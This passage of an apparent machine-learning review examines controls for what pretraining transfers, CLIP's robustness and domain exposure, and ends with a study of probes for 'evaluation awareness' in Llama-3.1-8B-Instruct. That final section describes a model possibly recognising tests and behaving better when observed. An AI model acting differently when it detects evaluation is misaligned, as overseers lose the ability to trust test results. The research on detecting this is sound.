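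Jiang and colleagues examined the cause in much smaller transformers, with two layers and four attention heads. In one task, the model saw 30 pairs of symbols and had to give the partner of one of them. Pretraining on brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98%. For adding numbers written in reverse, pretraining on a simple cellular automaton worked better. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) also found that different algorithms improved different skills, and that pretraining on an algorithm helped with multiplication more than pretraining on web text did. These differences count against the idea that any pretraining just gives better initial weights, since such weights should help with all of these tasks to a similar degree.

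### Scrambled sequences and scrambled weights

In one of two controls on these small transformers, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each pretraining sequence, which preserves how often each symbol occurs but destroys the relation between input and output. Performance fell to that of a network without pretraining. Extra training and symbol frequencies together are therefore not enough to produce the gain.

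In the other control, they left the data intact and shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which kept the weight values the same but changed their positions. Accuracy dropped dramatically, so the gain does not come from pretraining adjusting the size of the weights. They also tested whether pretraining helps merely by making attention sharper, so that each head concentrates on fewer positions. Training new networks with a penalty that favours sharp attention did not reproduce the gain.

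Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison with a model of 400 million parameters:

| Initial weights | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| Random | 17.83 |
| Random, with simple statistics taken from automaton-trained weights | 17.77 |
| Set by a formula that imitates attention patterns in trained transformers | 17.81 |
| Trained on cellular automata | 16.32 |

The simple statistics recover about 4% of the gain. Both groups therefore have good evidence that the arrangement of the weights matters. But shuffling or resampling destroys every kind of arrangement at once, including any learned method for finding rules and more generic properties, such as a tendency of the weights to respond most strongly to the directions in which their inputs vary most.

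### Which weights carry the gain

To find which layers were responsible for the gain, Lee and colleagues reset one type of layer to random values after the automaton stage, then trained the model on text or code. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance most in both cases. On web text, resetting the feed-forward and normalisation layers helped, so these layers had apparently learned things about automata that interfered with language.

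A plausible benefit of attention is the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and looks at what came after it. Lee and colleagues measured this behaviour on repeated random sequences and set a threshold that only 1% of the heads in untrained models exceeded. After training on automata, roughly a fifth of all heads exceeded it, 22 times as many as before. Training on automata therefore produced a mechanism that could be useful for language. Determining how much of the lower perplexity depends on that mechanism would still require disabling those heads and repeating the language training.

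For natural language, Jiang and colleagues found instead that the feed-forward layers contributed more. Attention contributed more to pure code, and both mattered for mixtures of text and code. The two groups used different source data and architectures, and neither result explains the other. Their method also has a weakness. Layers that have trained together can come to depend on one another, so replacing one type may do damage by disrupting the rest.

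Transferring a whole network can give misleading results, as the small models show. After pretraining on copying sequences, transferring only the attention layers gave an accuracy on the pairs task 80 percentage points higher than transferring everything. Researchers who had tested only the complete network might have concluded that copying teaches nothing useful for the task, because transferring the other layers masked the benefit.

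### More training, or better training?

In *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, Nomura (2026) pretrained very small transformers, most with about 33,000 parameters, on music. After three passes through a set of Wikipedia articles, a network with no pretraining had a perplexity of 423.0, while one pretrained on piano performances reached 373.2. A third network reached 371.5 after pretraining on artificial music, which a program composed by repeating and varying short motifs, although it had three times as much music to learn from. So the gain does not depend on anything found only in the work of human composers. Pretraining does, however, use extra computation that could have gone into training on the target text instead.

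Adding English poetry between the music and the Wikipedia articles lowered perplexity to 349.0. To control for the extra computation, Nomura trained a network on Wikipedia alone for five passes instead of three. It reached 367.3, achieving about three quarters of the gain and beating both networks that had music but no poetry. The remaining advantage is hard to attribute to music because the control matches the training steps spent on poetry and Wikipedia but leaves out the music stage, which could last up to 200 passes. The poetry also provided English text that the control lacked.

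Nomura also trained larger networks, with about 400,000 parameters, until a further pass through the data improved perplexity by less than 2.5%. The networks trained on music, then poetry, then prose still had a lower average perplexity (113.0) than those trained without music or poetry (119.7), and they did better in all five pairs of runs. Nomura concludes that music provides structural knowledge that longer training on text cannot replace. This comparison has the same flaw, because the networks trained on music were also trained on poetry. Training a network on poetry and prose alone would have separated the two contributions.

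### When a control removes the explanation

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the cellular-automaton experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text. With the original settings, they reproduced a gain from training on automata first, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then reduced only the spread of the token embeddings' random initial values, from 1 to 0.02. This improved the perplexity of the model trained without automata by 9.0%. The model trained on automata improved less, and the two models' perplexities became indistinguishable.

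The earlier comparison with weight statistics could easily have missed this. Lee and colleagues varied the starting weights of the layers they carried over from the automaton stage. They discarded the embeddings after that stage, so every model began language training with new random ones. If these embeddings started at an unsuitable scale, all the models were affected, and pretraining on automata may have helped mainly by preparing the other layers to handle that scale. Stern and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They also kept the original amount of automaton data instead of searching for the best amount under the new setting, so their result shows that the reported gain was fragile, but not that automata can never help a well-initialised model.

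Stern and colleagues ran further experiments with a model of 336 million parameters, choosing the best initialisation for each method. Some of the gain from automata and brackets remained when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but it disappeared at 1 billion. This pattern would make sense if the model learns something real from the artificial data that it would soon learn from text anyway.

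The gain also disappeared when the total amount of computation was fixed. Training partly on artificial data never gave a lower loss on natural language than training only on text, even when the text-only runs repeated the same 100 million tokens many times. A few benchmark scores improved in the runs with the least computation, but using ordinary text instead of artificial data in the first stage improved the main score by a similar amount.

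Part of the advantage of automata over an equal amount of text may come from restarting the optimiser. Researchers usually restart the optimiser and its learning rate between the first stage and the main training, for both text and artificial data. Stern and colleagues found that this restart made the final loss worse when both stages used text, so a text control with a restart is weaker than it should be.

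Stern and colleagues also kept measuring how well their models predicted automata, brackets and code after the switch to natural language. Performance on all three began to decline immediately. Mixing the same data in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the results on language. The researchers interpret the decline as a sign that training on language gradually overwrites what the first stage taught. However, a model could lose its accuracy on automata and still keep the general method for inferring rules. One test would be to compare how quickly it relearns automata with how quickly a model with no previous exposure learns them.

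A similar reversal happened in *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour and cannot try out actions. Reid and colleagues (2022) reported that a transformer learned these control tasks better after pretraining on Wikipedia, which suggested that knowledge from language was useful for control. Wang and colleagues (2023) then matched the gain by pretraining on sequences of independent random symbols. Pretraining on sequences in which each symbol depended only on the previous one worked even better. The gain therefore does not require language, or even any relation between neighbouring symbols. Wikipedia could still help in a different way from random symbols, but a gain of that size is no longer a reason to think so.

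Independent random words were also the worst pretraining data for Papadimitriou and Jurafsky. They froze their LSTMs after pretraining, so any unhelpful patterns the LSTMs had learned remained. A network that continues to train can lose those patterns and still benefit from better-conditioned weights. Whether pretraining on such data helps may therefore depend on how much of the network continues to train.

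### Shuffled images

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) degraded the target data rather than the source data. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on four targets. Three were the photographs, clip art and quick line drawings in DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same kinds of object in different styles. The fourth was CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. They compared each network with one trained on the same target from random weights.

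Pretraining improved accuracy most on the photographs, as one would expect if the network reuses what it has learned about how objects look. But it also helped with line drawings and X-rays, and it sped up training on all four targets.

Neyshabur and colleagues then cut each 224-by-224-pixel DomainNet image into square blocks and rearranged the blocks at random. Large blocks still contain recognisable parts of objects. One-pixel blocks leave only the set of pixel colours, without shapes or textures. In the most extreme version, they also moved the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately. They trained and tested both kinds of network on the shuffled images.

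As the blocks became smaller, accuracy fell for both networks. The relative advantage of pretraining also shrank on photographs and clip art, which means that much of that advantage must come from learned visual features. On line drawings, it did not shrink consistently. Training speed, measured as the average training accuracy over 100 passes through the data, fell sharply with smaller blocks for networks with random initial weights, but much less for pretrained networks. Pretraining therefore made training faster even when the shapes the networks had learned were useless.

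Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this remaining benefit to low-level statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values, which shuffling preserves. But the networks trained on shuffled images also started with all the pretrained weights. Their advantage could also come from the size or arrangement of those weights, whether or not the pixel values resemble those in ImageNet. The experiment shows that this benefit doesn't depend on intact objects, but it doesn't identify the cause.

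The two benefits come from different stages of pretraining. Neyshabur and colleagues saved the network repeatedly during training on ImageNet and fine-tuned from each saved version. The improvement in speed levelled off at about the tenth version, while final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about the sixtieth. Early pretraining seems to make the weights easier to train, and later pretraining adds features that are useful for similar images. Researchers who report only faster learning may therefore be measuring something largely unrelated to the features they are interested in.

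Two networks fine-tuned on X-rays from the same ImageNet weights had very similar representations in the first group of layers, scoring 0.82 on centred kernel alignment, compared with 0.009 for two networks trained from random weights. For the DomainNet photographs, the weights of two fine-tuned networks were 193 apart, compared with 815 for two trained from scratch. Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned networks gave a network that still worked well, but averaging the weights of two trained from scratch did not.

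Neyshabur and colleagues interpret the similarity as evidence that the networks reuse the same features. That is possible, but two networks that start from identical weights and change little will resemble each other even in features that neither needs. Comparing the fine-tuned network with the original ImageNet network is more informative about where the features change. On X-rays, the similarity between these two was 0.62 in the first layer and only 0.05 in the last group of layers, so any features that survived are mostly in the early layers.

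### Matching only the weight statistics

If pretraining mainly provides weights of a suitable size, random weights of that size should work just as well. Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested this with convolutional networks for chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. For each layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, they calculated the mean and variance of the weights, then drew random weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The resulting network had no learned features but still gained much of the benefit of pretraining.

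*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on five medical datasets and four architectures. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a *vision transformer*, which divides an image into patches and relates them through attention. "Statistics" refers to random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones.

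| Target (number of images) | Network | Random weights | Statistics | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease (3,662) | ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| | DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| Skin lesions (25,331) | ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| | DeiT-S | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays (224,316) | ResNet-50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| | DeiT-S | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
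| Lymph-node tissue (327,680) | ResNet-50 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
| | DeiT-S | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the metric is AUROC for the X-rays and the tissue, recall for skin lesions, and a measure of agreement with the correct grade for retinal disease. On the two small datasets, pretrained weights help both networks considerably, and the statistics recover little or none of the gain. On the two large datasets, ResNet-50 gains almost nothing from pretrained weights, while DeiT-S still improves by 4 to 5 points, and the statistics again recover none of that improvement.

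Matsoukas and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a convolutional network's filters treat neighbouring pixels as related even before training. DeiT-S, a transformer, has to learn this from data, and even the largest medical datasets may be too small for it to learn better features than it gets from ImageNet. They also varied how much of each network received pretrained weights, filling the rest with random weights matched to the pretrained ones. The transformers depended mainly on the pretrained weights in their early layers, whereas the convolutional networks benefited more evenly from pretrained weights throughout.

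Matsoukas and colleagues regard the earlier finding as correct for a special case, convolutional networks on large datasets that look very different from photographs. Their results only partly support this. For ResNet-50 on lymph-node tissue, the statistics of the pretrained weights recover 0.011 of the 0.012 gained from pretraining. On chest X-rays, the dataset that both studies used, the statistics recover none of the gain, scoring 0.794 against 0.796 for ordinary random weights. Matsoukas and colleagues still count this as a case where feature reuse matters little, because of how they calculate their index. They take the difference between the scores with pretrained weights and with the statistics alone, and divide it by the score with pretrained weights. The result is close to zero whenever all the scores are similar, whether or not the statistics explain the small gain.

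### Pretraining on random labels

If weights with matched statistics fail to reproduce the benefit of pretraining, the arrangement of the weights matters, but a useful arrangement need not encode a concept. Maennel and colleagues (2020) pretrained image networks on photographs with random labels. The labels followed no rule, so the networks could fit them only by memorising individual images. Yet they often learned a new task with different images faster than networks that started from untrained weights, and correcting for the size of the weights did not remove the advantage.

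Maennel and colleagues traced the benefit of pretraining on random labels to an alignment between weights and inputs. Natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, such as more in overall brightness than in fine detail. During training, the weights come to vary most along related directions, whatever the labels are. But the later layers become specialised for the random labels, which can slow learning on the new task and hide the benefit of the early layers.

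Pretraining on random labels is a stricter test than matching means and variances when researchers want to attribute a gain to the concept in the source labels, because it preserves the source images, the amount of training and any alignment that results from them. If pretraining on true labels helps more than pretraining on random ones, the difference depends on the relation between images and labels. Part of that difference may still arise because random labels make the network specialise in a way that hurts transfer, so it is best to also compare networks in which only the early layers are transferred.

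### What each control isolates

| Control | Remains in place | Removed | What a surviving gain shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer source, such as shuffled sequences or random labels | The target and the experience of training | The structure in the source | The gain does not need that structure |
| Scrambled target, such as shuffled blocks | All the pretrained weights | The patterns in the target that learned features could detect | The gain does not need those features |
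| Matched weight statistics | The intact target and the size of the weights | The arrangement of the weights | The size of the weights is enough |

A gain that disappears is harder to interpret. Pretraining on a poorer source can leave the network with habits that hurt its performance. A scrambled target is harder for any network to learn, so the pretrained network has to be compared with an untrained one on the same scrambled data. Resampling the weights removes both learned concepts and the alignment that Maennel and colleagues found.

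Combining controls can narrow the explanation further. For example, fine-tuning a network with resampled weights on shuffled images would show whether the faster training that Neyshabur and colleagues observed comes from the size of the weights alone. All of these comparisons also need an untrained network with well-chosen settings as a baseline, because a badly initialised baseline can produce an apparent gain from pretraining that none of the three controls would detect.

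## Whether the target domain was new to the network

An untrained baseline can show how much a network gained from pretraining, but not whether the pretraining data included the target domain. Suppose researchers fit a probe to photographs and test it, unchanged, on sketches. Sketches are new to the probe, but the network may have learned from millions of them. If it did, the probe's success doesn't show that what the network learned from photographs extends to an unfamiliar domain.

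When most image networks learned from ImageNet, it was a minor concern that a network might already have seen the target domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used automatic classifiers to count the *renditions* in several training sets, meaning sketches, paintings and other images that simplify an object's texture. On a strict count, renditions make up 0.4% of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. They make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, a collection of 200 million captioned images from the web, or about 16 million images. Nobody selected the images in LAION-200M by domain, and there are far too many to check by hand.

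### The early claim about CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network. Training on 400 million captioned web images moves each image's vector towards the vector of its caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, researchers write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choose the class whose caption vector is closest to the picture's vector. They call this zero-shot because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the test dataset, although it may have seen similar images in training.

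In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP on seven datasets that share classes with ImageNet but differ in the kind of image. They include ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) and ImageNet-R (art and other renditions). A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these datasets by up to 75%.

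Radford and colleagues also searched the training data for copies of test images. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, so CLIP's results are unlikely to depend on copied test images. But they did not count other sketches of the same objects, and CLIP could have learned the domain from those.

### Accuracy on the line

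A network that is better at classifying photographs will usually be better at classifying sketches too, so high target accuracy may reflect nothing more than high source accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a measure called *effective robustness*. They plotted the source and target accuracy of many ordinary networks and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts one from the other. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is the distance by which it exceeds the prediction:

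$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{target}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}(f)\big)$$

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that the curve is often almost exactly a straight line once both accuracies are converted with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of $\Phi$ in the earlier error formula. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variance. Changing the architecture, the training time or the number of training images moved models along the same line.

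Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose ordinary networks that sort images into 1,000 classes follow the line $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{target}}) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}) - 1$:

| Network (invented) | Photographs | Sketches | Predicted for sketches | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 93% | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| C | 84% | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
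| B, with half its answers replaced by random guesses | 47% | 35% | 14% | +21 points |

B classifies more sketches correctly than C, but the line predicts this from B's accuracy on photographs. Only C's sketch accuracy needs a further explanation. The last row shows how the measure can mislead. Guessing lowers accuracy on both photographs and sketches, but it lowers the predicted sketch accuracy even more, so the measure rises. Taori and colleagues therefore also require an intervention to raise target accuracy, which they call *relative robustness*.

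Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines occur. Each of two classes forms a round Gaussian cloud, and a linear classifier has source accuracy $\Phi(r)$, where $r$ is the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary, in units of the scatter. In the target, the distance between the classes changes by a factor $a$, the scatter changes by a factor $k$, and the class centres move in a random direction. In many dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the movement hardly affects the classifier. Target accuracy is then about $\Phi(ar/k)$, which puts every classifier on a line with slope $a/k$.

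The argument requires the classifier to be independent of the random direction. A classifier whose pretraining data contained information about the shift can end up above the line. So a network above the line may have learned an unusually general concept from the source domain, or its pretraining data may have included the target domain.

The line also has known exceptions. Miller and colleagues found no line for images of tissue samples from different hospitals, where networks with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images gave a poor linear fit ($R^2 = 0.44$), but noise with the same covariance as the images gave a good one (0.93), as their model predicts. The curve in Taori's study bends sharply for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Networks weaker than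 that ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger ones. Researchers therefore need to plot many networks before they can call one of them exceptional.

Pretraining on other data moves a network off the line only in some cases. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet may make networks more tolerant of changes in viewpoint, which would help with photographs from new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

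### What gave CLIP its advantage

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions, the wording of the class descriptions at test time, and the training objective.

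To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr. They trained one network on these images with CLIP's method and another as an ordinary classifier. Both followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP, so captions alone do not produce the advantage. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that CLIP models trained on several web collections were robust to changes from ImageNet, whereas those trained on the captioned ImageNet images were not.

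In the reverse experiment, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues kept the web images and removed most of the language. They used 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training gives effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted datasets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the same collection, and its effective robustness was similar.

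Different class descriptions raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as in the last row of the invented example. Other networks trained on ImageNet with objectives like CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had found that training on fewer images from the same distribution lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. These results left the training distribution as the main cause.

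Fang, Ilharco and colleagues say the important property of the distribution is its diversity. This could mean that varied photographs teach a network features general enough to work on sketches, which would be transfer to a new domain. It could also mean that a diverse collection contains sketches, in which case recognizing them would be ordinary learning.

### Removing similar images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility by removing training images that resemble test images. They had reason to suspect such images, because 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in the original LAION collection, while only 0.04% had near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set. CLIP also classified about 69% of the sketches with duplicates correctly, but only 35%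 of those with no similar counterpart.

They measured similarity as the cosine between two images' vectors in an existing CLIP model. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. This removed much more than near-duplicates. The remaining LAION images were no closer to any test image than the closest image in ImageNet's training set.

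The full training set combined LAION-200M with ImageNet, for a total of 201 million images. Removing 8.3 million images similar to ImageNet-Sketch before training a new CLIP model lowered accuracy on that dataset from 50.2% to 44.8%. Removing 5.7 million similar to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. Based on the trend among ImageNet-trained networks, a model with the filtered model's ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, about 30 points lower than the filtered model did. The researchers concluded that highly similar images could not explain most of CLIP's performance and suggested that it had learned more general features from the scale and diversity of its training data.

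They also noted that the filter might remove sketches of dogs when the test contained a sketch of a dog, but leave sketches of cats and other objects. They did not try to remove the whole domain because they saw no clear way to define it. For example, a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph might or might not count as a sketch.

### Removing the domain

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used texture to distinguish natural images from renditions. An image counts as natural if it preserves fine texture and as a rendition if its texture is flat or simplified, while mixed and unclear cases count as ambiguous. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train domain classifiers. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images classified as natural really were natural, and did the same for renditions. These strict thresholds left 64% of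 LAION-200M unclassified but yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

They trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each. The table shows their average accuracy on test sets cleaned with the same classifiers:

| Training set | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
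| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A network trained only on natural images is less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on the random sample. It is slightly more accurate on natural images, so the filter did not simply produce a worse network. The gap on renditions is smaller on the original, uncleaned test sets (22.0% against 40.7%), partly because some of those sets contain ordinary photographs.

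The random sample also differs from the natural set in other ways, such as containing many ambiguous images. The second and third rows are better controls because they replace some natural images with clear renditions and keep the total number of images fixed. The objects could still differ between the two domains, because the researchers did not control for this. Their comparisons with random samples gave similar relative losses for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the result is not specific to one dataset size.

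The two filters led to different results because the first one left most of the domain in place. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to the 2023 training set, from which images similar to any of six test sets had been removed, they found that at least 6.4% of it was still renditions, compared with 7.9% before filtering. CLIP could learn the style from these renditions, which numbered at least 11 million, even if none closely matched a test image. The 2023 experiment therefore shows that CLIP did not need close matches to the test images. In the 2024 experiment, which removed renditions from the training set, CLIP's effective robustness on them fell close to that of ImageNet-trained networks, which shows that it did need the domain.

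*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP outperformed standard models mostly on natural shifts, meaning datasets of unmodified images, and generally did no better on the other shifts in the benchmark. A network with generally more robust features should have an advantage on more of these tests.

### When the training data is closed

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could run these experiments because LAION is public. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so outsiders have to rely on the company's overlap analysis, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out. They can train a substitute model on public data, but it may perform differently from the original in the domain being tested. One CLIP model trained on LAION nearly matches OpenAI's on ImageNet (62.9% against 63.4%), but it scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 10 points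 lower on ImageNet-A. Researchers can therefore filter LAION to show that exposure to renditions matters, but not to measure exactly how much it contributed to OpenAI's model.

Outsiders can also use test data that did not exist when the developers collected the training data. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, is newer than CLIP's training data, so CLIP cannot have been trained on its images. But CLIP was trained on many other photographs of objects, so ObjectNet's date guarantees only that the examples were new to CLIP, not that the domain was.

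A mathematics problem written after a language model was trained cannot have been in its training text, but thousands of similar problems with worked solutions may have been. Solving the new problem is evidence that the model did not memorise that problem, but it does not show whether the model can solve an unfamiliar kind.

Recoding a test can also make its form unfamiliar, but only in the parts that change. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Gemma 2 could classify most product reviews from the words left intact. If a model does worse on a recoded test, it may have memorised the original questions, or the new symbols may make any question harder. Researchers could separate these causes by recoding two equally difficult sets of questions, one published before training and one newly written. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that recoding lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% on the published questions and from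 80% to 75% on the new ones. The unfamiliar symbols then probably account for about 5 points of the fall on the published questions, and the other 15 or so need another explanation, such as memorisation.

Researchers can also use effective robustness to check whether a model may have trained on a test's questions, without access to its training data. They plot many models' accuracy on a new test against their accuracy on an old, published test of the same kind, and fit a line. A model far below the line does better on the old questions than its accuracy on the new ones would predict, so it may have trained on them. If every model trained on the old questions, the whole line shifts and no model stands out.

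### What exposure leaves open

Even when a network was trained on the target domain, it may represent a concept the same way in both domains. CLIP is trained to match photographs and drawings of dogs with similar captions. It could learn one set of features that responds to dogs in either style, or separate features for photographs and drawings that lead to the same caption. CLIP would classify both kinds of picture correctly in either case, so its accuracy can't show which features it learned.

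A probe fitted to photographs and then tested on sketches provides more information, because it can succeed only if the directions in the two domains overlap to some extent, whatever the network saw during training. Its success still does not show that the network would extend the concept to a domain absent from its training. A monitor meant to work on unfamiliar inputs depends on whether the network can do this.

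Exposure to a domain in pretraining also does not guarantee that a classifier will transfer to it. Radford and colleagues froze their best CLIP model's representations and fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Almost all of the effective robustness disappeared, although the network and its pretraining data were unchanged.

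Networks can also transfer some of what they learn to domains they have hardly seen. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling MNIST's handwritten digits in CLIP's training data, yet CLIP classified 88% of them correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. A simple classifier trained on the raw pixels does better, but it learns from labelled MNIST examples. In the 2024 experiments, the 17.8% accuracy on renditions after training only on natural images is also far above chance, since each test set has at least 200 classes. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so they had learned something useful for renditions from the natural images. But adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of natural images.

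## Probes that read the format of a prompt

A probe can succeed in a domain that is new to the network without having found the intended concept, because the input format may indicate the label in both domains. For example, if captions always appear above squares and below circles, the probe may learn only where the caption is.

Testing on more datasets does not expose the problem if they share the same layout. If a fraction $q$ of the pictures in a target dataset have the caption in the usual place for their shape, a probe that reads only the caption's position has an accuracy of exactly $q$ on that dataset. If $q = 1$ for green, yellow and purple pictures too, the probe would seem to have learned shape in every colour. To find out whether it has, researchers have to break the link between shape and caption position by making squares with the caption below and circles with the caption above.

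### Crossing context with format

*Evaluation awareness* is a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Test results would be misleading if a model behaved better when it recognized a test, so several groups have trained probes to separate activations on test prompts from those on ordinary requests. But test prompts mostly come from benchmarks with rigid templates, such as multiple-choice questions, while ordinary requests are conversational, so a probe can separate the two by format alone.

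Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The design crosses context (test or ordinary use) with format (benchmark or casual) to give four groups of prompts:

- benchmark tests, taken from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard collections of questions;
- casual tests, which are the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations;
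- casual requests, which are the first messages of real conversations in the ShareGPT collection;
- rewritten requests, which are ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had turned into benchmark questions.

The standard probe trains only on benchmark tests and casual requests, as in earlier work. The benchmark tests were originally much longer (a median of 248 characters against 113), so Devbunova sampled the ShareGPT messages to match their lengths. The matching covers only these two groups. The casual tests are shorter and the rewritten requests slightly longer. A second probe trains on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation":

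| Training data | Benchmark tests | Casual tests | Casual requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe is almost perfect on the two groups it was trained on. Its average accuracy over all four groups is only 51%, because it classifies by format whenever format and context disagree. Tone doesn't explain this, since the probe classified almost none of the casual requests as evaluation after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in formal, academic language without adding a template.

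The standard probe's failure does not mean that the model has no information about context. Let $e$ be $+1$ for a test and $-1$ for ordinary use, let $f$ be $+1$ for benchmark format and $-1$ for casual format, and suppose the representation is $(ae,\ bf)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two signals. In the standard training data $e$ always equals $f$, so the difference between the class means points along $(a, b)$ and the probe's score is

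$$\text{score} = a^2 e + b^2 f$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, benchmark tests score 5, rewritten requests 3, casual tests −3 and casual requests −5. The probe misclassifies both mixed groups, although the first coordinate gives the context perfectly. If the probe is trained on equal numbers of prompts from all four groups, format no longer differs between the classes on average, so the direction becomes $(a, 0)$ and the probe reads context. Devbunova likewise does not claim that the model lacks evaluation awareness.

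### What the second probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups has learned the underlying concept. But the probe's test prompts are a random fifth of the same data, so they come from the same sources as its training prompts. Every ordinary request in the data comes from ShareGPT, and every evaluation prompt comes from one of four research datasets. A probe that recognised these datasets would get the same results.

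The casual tests make this explanation quite likely. They are single lines from the start of a conversation, with nothing to indicate that anyone is testing the reader. The typical style of MuTual dialogues explains a perfect score on such lines much better than a concept of evaluation does.

Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks that neither probe was trained on. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as evaluation. We would expect this if the second probe had learned to recognise particular datasets, although many of these prompts are plain harmful requests that a real user might also send. Devbunova reports that Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that their own probes consistently classified safety benchmarks as tests, so probes for the same concept can give opposite results on the same kind of data.

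A stricter test would use cross-condition generalization. Researchers would fit a probe to distinguish tests from ordinary requests when both are in benchmark format, then apply it to tests and ordinary requests in casual format, drawn from different datasets. Format could not help the probe separate tests from ordinary requests in either condition, and recognising datasets from the first condition could not help it in the second.

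The labels may also be the wrong standard for judging the probe, because they record where each prompt came from, while evaluation awareness concerns whether the model takes the prompt to be a test. A person who received a rewritten request with four options labelled A to D could reasonably suspect a test. The standard probe's output may therefore match how the model interprets these prompts even though it misidentifies their origin. The crossed design shows that a probe relies on format, but finding out whether the model does too would require a separate measurement.

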